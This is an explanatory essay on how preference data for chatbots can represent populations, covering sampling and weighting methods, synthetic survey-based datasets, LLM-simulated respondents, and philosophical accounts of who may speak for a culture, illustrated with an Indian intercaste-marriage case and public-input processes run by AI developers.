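They trained three small Llama models: one on the panel's choices alone, one on everyone's choices with each person weighted by their chance of being picked for such a panel, and one on everyone's choices without weights. They then asked the models 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, ranked the answers by how well they fitted the principles.

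The panel's model beat the unweighted model 62% of the time, while the weighted model did so only 52% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing a representative panel works better than correcting the data afterwards.

That conclusion is doubtful because they also prove that training with these weights is equivalent, on average, to training on a panel drawn from the lottery. If the panel's demographic mix explained its success, the weighted model should have shared much more of that success. The team drew only one panel for the main experiment, so its members may by chance have had preferences that suited the principles. The panel also supplied only about a tenth as many comparisons as the full dataset, so the team repeated its data about 20 times to give every model the same number of training steps. Shorter training left the ranking unchanged but narrowed the gaps slightly.

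The 52% is probably a better guide to what demographic correction achieved, but that model also differed in another way. Its training first gave each person equal weight, regardless of how many comparisons they had made. Training on several panels, and on groups of 145 people picked without quotas, would distinguish between these explanations.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Under the quotas, a married Protestant graduate in Leeds counted the same as one in Ohio. If people who share the seven traits still differ by country, as the survey evidence suggests, a panel can closely match the American figures for those traits and still not represent Americans.

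### Estimating groups with few or no annotators

Weighting can't help a group with no annotators, and it works badly for a group with very few. If age, gender and education were unrelated in Community Alignment's Indian sample, it would contain two or three women over 55 without a degree, a group that makes up nearly a tenth of Indian adults.

Multilevel regression with poststratification is a common way to deal with such gaps. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) sets out the steps with an example about maths anxiety among students, and they carry over to preference data:

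1. Divide the target population into cells, such as women over 55 without a degree in one state, and find out how many people are in each.
2. Fit a model that predicts people's choices from the traits that define the cells.
3. Use the model to estimate the preference in every cell, then average the estimates according to the number of people in each cell.

The model borrows information from similar people when a cell is thin. A simplified formula is:

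estimate = (n × share in the cell + k × share the model expects) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of annotators in the cell, and k sets how much weight the model's prediction gets. If all four annotators in a cell prefer A, the model predicts 40%, and k is 16, the estimate is 52%. With 400 annotators who all prefer A, it would be 98%, and with no annotators it would be 40%.

The best-known success is a poll of about 350,000 users of Microsoft's Xbox games console before the 2012 American presidential election. Most were young men, but the adjusted results were close to the forecasts of leading poll analysts. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) stresses that the method needs background traits that predict the answer. Respondents to the Xbox poll had reported which party they supported and how they had voted last time. Preference datasets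 rarely record anything that predicts a choice between chatbot answers nearly as well as those traits predict a vote.

According to *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), the method also assumes that the researcher knows the make-up of the population and that the people who answer in each cell are like a random sample of that cell. India's latest complete census dates from 2011, so even the cell sizes are uncertain. The assumption about who answers failed in the grief example. Half of the 215 non-graduates in the sample preferred A, and a model would apply that figure to other non-graduates, giving roughly the same wrong answer as simple weighting.

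### Sending interviewers

The more direct repair is to ask the people the platforms miss. A survey team could draw a probability sample of adults and have an interviewer read each person two answers that are short enough to compare from memory, in the person's own language, and record the choice. The person would not need a computer, English or a bank account.

The datasets described so far did not recruit this way, so any figure for its cost in preference data would be a guess. The effective sample size does give a break-even point. Even if weighting works perfectly, 1,192 online annotators give about the same precision as 290 people picked at random. Interviews could therefore cost four times as much per person and still be as good value.

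Interviewers usually visit several homes in one place to save on travel, and neighbours tend to be alike. Lê and co-authors, in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, list this clustering among the things that reduce a survey's precision. With ten interviews per village and 5% of the variation lying between villages, the team would need about 420 people instead of 290, and the break-even cost would fall to just under three times.

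If the non-graduates who took part are unusual, the weighted result is about as accurate as a random sample of 14 people, and almost any competent fieldwork would be better value.

Calling people at random would not be enough to repair the sample. In the Indian vaccination surveys that Yang and colleagues compared, the telephone survey was much more accurate than the Facebook one but still 14 points off.

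The interviewer, or anyone else listening, can also affect the answer. A widow who privately finds religious condolences hollow may not choose the secular response while her in-laws can hear. She would have some privacy if she heard the answers through headphones and tapped one of two coloured buttons. Recruiting through farming cooperatives, women's groups or temples might win more trust than sending a stranger to the door, but it would over-represent members of those groups, and temples would reach few unbelievers.

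### Turning a national survey into preferences

Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from existing interviews in the Integrated Values Survey, which contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Trained interviewers collected most of these answers face to face. PRISM, by comparison, has nine people from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

The team kept the 41 of 59 groups of survey questions that it judged to be about values. It dropped the 18 on personal practices, such as attending religious services, and on perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair. Two researchers sorted the groups separately and agreed on about 80% of them before settling the rest. The filter is awkward for subjects such as grief, because it treats belief in God as a belief about the universe, not a value.

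The team then chose 100 people in each of 20 countries, in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education. A language model received each person's background and survey answers. For every group of questions, it wrote five situations in which the person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with a reply the person should like and one they should dislike. A second step expanded the replies to normal length.

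In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against joining and suggests reporting the danger through official channels.

Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 such comparisons, although multiplying 2,000 people, 41 groups and five situations gives 410,000. Of the 50 they checked by hand, 49 matched the person's survey answers, but a few details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

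A sample of one hundred people can match a country's age and education profile but include very few people from its smaller communities. If a religious minority makes up 2% of the population, such a sample would include two of its members on average, and 13% of such samples would include none.

### How much of each country survived training

The team used direct preference optimization to train five small Llama models, each on one country's data. To test them, it used GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership that scored societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. The models answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini placed each answer on a seven-point scale.

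Training reduced the average distance between a model's scores and its country's scores by 15.7% for Japan, the smallest reduction, to 27.7% for India, the largest. Just telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the distance by 1.4–6.3%, which could be chance. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested only on Brazil, improved by 6–7%.

The real survey answers contributed much of this reduction. The team built a comparison Indian dataset with the same method but used invented personal descriptions instead of survey respondents. That dataset reduced the distance by 7%, compared with 18.1% for an equal amount of PLURAL data.

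But the five trained models ended up very similar. Pairs of countries differed by an average of 0.494 points on the GLOBE scales, while pairs of trained models differed by only 0.089, so training kept about 18% of the variation between countries. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the preferred replies without seeing the others, kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

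Training on Indian data brought the model 0.36 points closer to India's real scores, but swapping one country's model for another's would change the distance by no more than 0.089 points on average. Unless the Indian model is unusually distinct, most of its improvement must come from a shift that all five models made. The Indian model also remained 0.94 points from India's real scores, nearly twice the typical distance between two of the countries. Some of that gap may come from mismatched scales, since GPT-5 Mini scored the models, while the national scores came from middle managers' survey answers.

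Most of the loss seems to happen in training. Before training, a classifier using the synthetic comparisons could still identify which of the five countries a person came from 78% of the time, compared with 89.4% using the original survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues blame methods that make a model's answers more uniform. Disagreement within countries probably adds to the problem, because a reply that suits one Indian respondent may be one that another is supposed to dislike, so the model is trained both to give that reply and to avoid it.

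### What a values survey leaves out

National surveys miss people too. They usually sample households, which leaves out prisoners, homeless people and many migrant workers who live in dormitories. Interviewers also often can't work safely in war zones. The Integrated Values Survey translates its questions into widely spoken languages, so people who speak less common ones may have to answer in a second language or be left out. It also has no data on roughly half the world's countries.

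The same answer can also mean different things in different places. A parent who says that children should learn obedience may be thinking of table manners or of an arranged marriage. When a language model turns that answer into a situation, the situation has to reflect a particular meaning, which may be the one most common in American writing.

The largest gap is between what people value and which chatbot replies they want. In the YouGov survey for Community Alignment, the main dimensions of the World Values Survey did not separate countries on everyday prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people directly about chatbot replies and shouldn't assume that findings from values surveys apply to them.

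People's values only weakly predict even their other survey answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used the European Social Survey to predict 15 attitudes from people's country, background and personal values, which together explained only 19% of the variation. A developer who infers from a woman's survey answers that she would want a religious reply to her grief will often be wrong.

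Adding a few pairs of chatbot answers to an existing national survey would test the link cheaply, because the interviewers, the sample and the values questions would already be in place. A few extra minutes with each person would show whether people who say God is important also pick the religious condolence.

### Language models in place of people

Some researchers and companies go further and have a language model play the respondents. This costs very little and works for any country, but the simulated people are too predictable and too alike.

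Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 real people in 28 European countries. Relative to the spread of real answers, the descriptions accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the people's. Given the description "devout, rural, aged 70", a model nearly always produces the answer expected of such a person, but real people who fit that description often disagree with each other. The correlation between the simulated answers and the actual person's answers was only 0.26 to 0.28. Running the same description again restored little of the missing disagreement.

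Models also underestimate the differences between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday situations, such as laughing at a funeral. They compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people, mostly students. The models' estimates varied between societies 43–49% as much as the ratings did, or about half as much after a correction for sampling error.

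The models were also poor at estimating which societies were stricter. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the real ratings at 0.23 to 0.33 on average. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how societies differ on these, and did badly on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper.

Asking in the local language helped modestly, though not always by making the models more accurate about how societies differed. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' answers were closest or nearly closest to the models' own estimates for the United States.

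Newer models may do better than these four, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but earlier models had the same weakness on a different subject. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four earlier models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their personal details. After accounting for those details, actual life satisfaction differed between countries by up to about 3 points on a ten-point scale, but the models' predictions usually differed by no more than 1. An ordinary regression fitted to survey data was more accurate than any of the models. Most of the models made larger errors in poorer countries with less internet access, where annotation platforms also have the fewest people.

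## Who has the standing to speak for a culture?

Nobody has the standing to speak for a whole culture on every question, though some people have a better claim than others to speak on a particular question. Better sampling can't determine who those people are. Suppose a 27-year-old woman in India tells a chatbot that her parents have found her a husband, but she wants to marry a man from another caste. One candidate response urges her to trust her parents' judgment. The other tells her that the choice is hers and explains how to register a civil marriage.

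Suppose a developer has fixed every fault in its sample. Its interviewers visit adults chosen at random across India, speak to each one alone in their own language, and find that 60% prefer the first response. The developer now knows, to within a few points, what share of Indian adults prefer that response. It still doesn't know whether a retired man in another state should have as much say as the woman herself over what a chatbot tells her. It also has to decide whether the majority that counts is India's, her state's, her religion's or her caste's, and these may disagree.

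A good poll is more useful for testing someone's claim to speak for a group than for giving anyone that standing. *Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) describes how Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented himself in 2015 as an emissary of all Jewish people when he opposed a nuclear deal with Iran. A critic replied that 52% of American Jews supported their own government's diplomacy with Iran. That figure undermined Netanyahu's claim, but it didn't make anyone else the group's representative.

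### Four grounds for speaking for a group

In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin described four views of representation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains them, a representative can hold a position through an accepted procedure, stand for people as a symbol, resemble them, or act in their interests. Disputes about annotators mostly concern procedure and resemblance, along with two other grounds, knowledge of the group and a stake in the outcome. A developer would recruit different people for the question about marriage depending on which of these grounds it used.

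| Ground | Who would judge the two responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | A sample that matches Indian adults on traits such as sex, age, caste and religion | Somebody has to choose the traits |
| Authorisation | Delegates from community bodies, or citizens picked by public lottery | Rival bodies claim to speak for the same people |
| Knowledge | Family lawyers, counsellors and researchers who have followed such marriages | Knowing what happens to couples doesn't settle what they should want |
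| Stake | Unmarried adults, couples who married across caste, and their parents | Nobody knows how much each stake should count |

A probability sample represents a population by resembling it. Pitkin objected that resemblance leaves no room for accountability, and annotators are an extreme case. Voters can question a legislator who resembles them and vote that person out, but the woman in India can't find out who preferred the first response, ask them why or replace them.

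The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that disadvantaged groups benefit from representatives who resemble them, but only in some circumstances. Members of a group may communicate better with one another where there is a history of mistrust, and they may notice interests nobody has yet put into words. Their presence in an institution can also show that the group is fit to govern, or give the institution more legitimacy after past discrimination.

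Anonymous annotators can do little for a group's public standing because nobody sees them. They also can't easily express a new idea by choosing between two finished answers. A Dalit woman, from a caste long treated as untouchable, could probably contribute more by writing prompts and answers about marriage than by choosing between two answers that a model wrote.

Authorisation can come from an election, an appointment or a lottery. A platform or vendor picks ordinary annotators, so they have no such authority from the people they are supposed to represent. A developer could turn to community organisations instead, but these often contradict one another. In 2017 India's Supreme Court ended instant triple talaq, which let a Muslim man divorce his wife by saying "talaq" three times. Muslim women's groups had asked the court to end the practice, while the All India Muslim Personal Law Board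 had argued that it should not interfere, and India's Muslims had elected neither the groups nor the board.

People may also trust someone's judgment without authorising them to decide. *Democracy and AI*, a review by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, reports that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. They were judging AI's competence, so a company could not treat their answer as permission to govern them.

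Knowledge matters most when a response contains facts. Under India's Special Marriage Act of 1954, couples generally have to give 30 days' public notice, which can alert hostile relatives. A family lawyer would know to put that warning in the second response, and polling annotators could not replace that knowledge. But even a lawyer who has watched many such marriages fail has no special authority to tell the woman which risks are worth taking.

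Salkin points out that a strong version of this argument, which holds that only members of a group can understand that group, goes too far. If outsiders can't understand a group's values at all, its members can't explain those values to them. A developer's engineers would then learn nothing from Dalit annotators, however many they recruited.

The case for recruiting people with a stake is that they will live with the consequences, but it is hard to decide how heavily to count them. Suppose unmarried people under 30 make up 15% of adults, and 35% of them prefer the response that favours the parents' choice, compared with 64% of everyone else. Counting everyone equally gives that response 60% support. If each unmarried young person counts four times as much, support falls to 52%, and at six times as much, it falls to 49%. Choosing the weight is a moral decision rather than a statistical one,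 and it determines which response wins.

A developer can use different grounds for standing for different tasks. Lawyers can check the facts, people who have faced such a decision can write the prompts and responses, and a random sample can show how divided the public is.

### Speaking for India without knowing it

Some people represent others without having sought the role. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, Salkin defines an informal political representative as anyone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on public matters, although no formal procedure gave them that role. For example, a woman who complained about her own street at a city council meeting would become her neighbourhood's representative if the councillors took her complaint as the neighbourhood's. Salkin describes some people who become representatives despite their protests and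 others who never find out that they have.

Many annotators are probably in the same position as the woman at the meeting. Community Alignment told annotators to rely only on their own opinions. If a developer trains a model on the Indian annotators' choices and advertises it as reflecting Indian values, the developer is treating them as India's representatives, even though they never claimed to speak for other Indians.

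Salkin's definition covers annotators even if recruitment quotas count as a formal procedure, because the quotas selected people to report their own preferences, not to speak for anyone else. The developer later used those preferences to represent the whole country.

Salkin argues that audiences owe something to the people they make speak for a group. A developer could tell annotators beforehand how it will label their choices and let them withdraw if they object.

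Developers also speak for others when they decide what the choices mean. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She worries that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand the message, and that privileged people who speak for the oppressed have often strengthened the oppression. An American company that announces what Indian women want from marriage may make it harder for Indian women who say otherwise to be heard.

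Alcoff rejects the general rule that people should speak only for themselves, because silence can abandon people who need support and because what anyone says affects others anyway. Similarly, a company can publish each annotator's choices without claiming that they represent anyone, but its chatbot still has to answer the woman in India. Alcoff instead asks speakers to examine their motives and position, accept responsibility for what they say and look at its actual effects. For a developer, that would include asking Indian women what happened after they followed the chatbot's advice.

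### People whom a group's spokespeople overlook

Even a willing and well-informed spokesperson has to leave out some views, because members of a group disagree. In a 1998 essay on cultural essentialism, the philosopher Uma Narayan criticises the habit of describing a culture as a sealed package with a few defining values. She argues that a culture's powerful members accept some changes as harmless and selectively denounce others as a betrayal of tradition.

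In India, a family may use a website that filters men by caste to find their daughter a husband, without being accused of abandoning Indian culture. But if she meets a man from another caste online, relatives may call her Westernised. Researchers who record arranged marriage within one's caste as "the Indian view" in a dataset are siding with the relatives.

Narayan allows general statements about a culture, but she asks people to check whether each one is accurate and whom it helps or harms. "In 2026, 60% of a random sample of Indian adults preferred this response" meets the first requirement because it gives a date and shows disagreement, whereas a claim that Indians value family over individual choice does not.

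Political philosophers call the less powerful members of a group "minorities within minorities", a phrase that covers women even though they are often not a minority in number. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin argued that giving rights to cultural groups can strengthen the men who run them. She thought the danger was greatest in family life, because many traditions control women most closely in marriage, divorce and the care of children. She wanted young women in particular to take part in negotiations over group rights, because older women often help to enforce the rules.

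Some of Okin's critics replied that she treated women in non-Western cultures as victims and discounted the opinions of older women who defended their traditions. This is a fair objection to assuming what women would say if they were free, but a weaker one to asking them. A developer who recruits more young women for questions about marriage may find that many of them prefer the response that favours their parents.

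A sample can have the right share of young women and still leave out those with little schooling. If age and sex were unrelated in Community Alignment's Indian sample, women under 35 made up about 23% of it, almost exactly their share of Indian adults. But recruitment favoured graduates who knew English, so a young woman who left school at 14 and whose parents will choose her husband next year had very little chance of being included.

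In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Táíwò explains why this keeps happening. Influential people often try to do right by a marginalised group by deferring to whichever member is present. But that person is usually in the room because of how they differ from the rest of the group. Táíwò uses himself as an example. He is a professor whose parents came to the United States from Nigeria under rules that favoured skilled workers. About 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day.

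He calls the result elite capture, meaning that a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. They need not be acting in bad faith. Salkin cites the historian Barbara Ransby on the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, an American civil rights organisation whose founders concentrated on voting and on dignified treatment in public places. Desegregation let Black southerners sit where they liked on a bus, but many were sharecroppers who could still barely afford the fare.

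Táíwò accepts that deferring to the member in the room is often better than what people did before. An Indian engineer at an American company will probably spot mistakes about Indian weddings that her colleagues miss. But he objects that deference doesn't change who is in the room. He prefers the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that contaminated tap water was safe. Residents joined with scientists, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the officials wrong. In preference data, the equivalent would be a group of women in a small town who decide for themselves which questions about marriage to test, with engineers working for them.

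### Recording values that the developer rejects

Wider recruitment will bring in views that a developer considers unjust. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not impose their own values on PLURAL, their synthetic dataset. If a respondent strongly indicated that bribery was justifiable, or that men should have more right to jobs than women, PLURAL contains comparisons that defend that position. The team leaves other researchers to decide how to handle such values.

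There is a good case for recording these answers faithfully. A developer that deletes them replaces other people's judgment with its own but keeps their country's name on the data. It may also apply a double standard, since an American company is likely to notice illiberal views about women in Zimbabwe sooner than harsh views about prisoners at home. The answers also have uses besides training, because researchers can't tell whether a prejudice is declining if the dataset leaves it out.

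Training a model on survey answers goes further than collecting them. A survey answer states what one person believes, but PLURAL turns it into advice for a chatbot to give other people. If a model learns from respondents who want jobs to go to men first, the harm falls on the woman who asks it whether she should apply for a job. Because training tends to amplify majority views, the model may also tell her little about opposing ones.

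The conversion can also make a view more extreme. One survey question is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Someone who agrees might not want a chatbot to discourage women from working when jobs aren't scarce. If the synthetic situation leaves out the scarcity, the dataset attributes to that person an opinion they never expressed.

Averaged across the five countries, training with PLURAL barely moved the models closer to the real national scores for gender equality, although it improved most other dimensions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may conflict with less egalitarian values. They did not test this, but if they are right, the companies that built the underlying models had already settled part of the dispute without asking anyone in those countries.

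Munir and colleagues use two Sanskrit terms that help explain why both sides of the dispute can appeal to justice. *Niti* is fairness through consistent rules, and *nyaya* gives priority to removing actual injustice. A dataset that records every respondent the same way satisfies *niti*. Someone concerned with *nyaya* would want to know what happens to the women who take the chatbot's advice.

The most defensible policy is probably to keep the answers in the dataset and publish a separate rule about which ones may be used for training. The rule could, for example, let people's values shape the advice they receive about their own lives, but exclude advice to take bribes or deny other people jobs. The developer would have to apply the rule to every country, including its own.

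Such a rule is itself liberal, so it would not persuade everyone. It also gives no clear answer about marriage. The woman may think the choice of a husband is hers alone, while her parents think it belongs to the whole family. A chatbot can explain both views and the risks of each option, but if she asks for a recommendation, it can't satisfy both sides.

### Processes that give people more than a vote

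Several projects have let people propose rules, discuss them or control the data, instead of only choosing between answers. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of international discussions about AI.

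The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

| Process | Who took part | Who chose them | What they decided | Did it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | The organisers, through a survey company | Which principles to propose and support | No. The company trained a small test model on the result. |
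| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | OpenAI | How to rank answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected | No. Internal reviewers chose which changes to adopt. |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | More than 10,000 people in over 70 countries | The Project | Which hopes, fears and priorities to express | No. Companies and governments can use or ignore the findings. |
| CARE principles | Indigenous peoples, through their own institutions | Each people | Whether and how outsiders may use its data | Only where a law, contract or licence enforces them |

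*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not be the only people who decide how a model behaves. Participants in its 2023 exercise had more freedom than annotators usually have, because they could add their own statements as well as vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

The organisers still made many of the decisions. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in earlier trials had been confused. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible, which left 275. The team merged similar statements and rewrote them to suit the training method. Anthropic published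 these decisions, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

The final list kept only statements that won enough support in both of the opinion groups the software identified. That rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it removes the most contested subjects. It excluded both a statement that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. If participants in a similar exercise in India were divided over parents' authority in marriage, the list would probably include nothing about it, and the model would rely on whatever its developer had already taught it.

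In a test covering nine kinds of social difference, the resulting model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and people found the two equally helpful. Anthropic later used this research to add a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the company still makes the final decisions. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it calls the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Readers can send feedback, but the company doesn't have to follow it.

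OpenAI reached people in more countries but gave them a narrower task. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. They ranked four answers to each prompt and could write their own criteria for judging them. They did not read the Model Spec. The company then used a model to rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which may have raised the agreement.

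Where people disagreed with the Spec, researchers and an automated system drafted changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the changes matched what participants had meant. The company acknowledges that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. More recently, OpenAI has described collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism, which is accurate because participants can comment but OpenAI makes the decisions.

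The Global Dialogues reach the most countries but few people in each. The Project ran six rounds in 2025. If 10,000 participants had been spread evenly across those rounds and 70 countries, each round would have had about 24 people per country. Participants discuss trade-offs before giving their views, so their answers may be more considered than quick survey responses. Meta, Cohere and government bodies in Taiwan, Britain and the United States have used the findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. The Project aims for several governments and AI companies to build public input into their model release decisions by 2027.

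A related programme in India comes closer to what Táíwò recommends. Samiksha, which the Project started with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian organisation that provides paid data work, has workers write the questions as well as judge the answers. They have produced more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 evaluations. The organisers chose the fields, such as health, farming and law, and the evaluations concern qualities like accuracy and usefulness more than values. But a worker could ask the legal chatbot, in her own words, about marrying outside her caste, which an annotator who sees only ready-made prompts can't do.

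The CARE principles give participants the most power on paper, because they let a people refuse. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech-recognition tools from recordings that Māori speakers contributed, and has kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to outside companies. Refusal gives a community real power when a developer needs data that only the community holds, but less when the developer can collect similar material from the internet or generate it with a model.

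In India, the principles would fit a people such as the Santals, who have their own language and marriage customs, better than "Indian culture" as a whole, which has no institution that could give consent. But community control would not protect everyone within the community. A Santal council made up mostly of older men might refuse a study of marriage that young women wanted, or agree to one and answer the questions itself. A developer could respect the council's right to refuse and still take part only if young women chose some of the annotators and questions.
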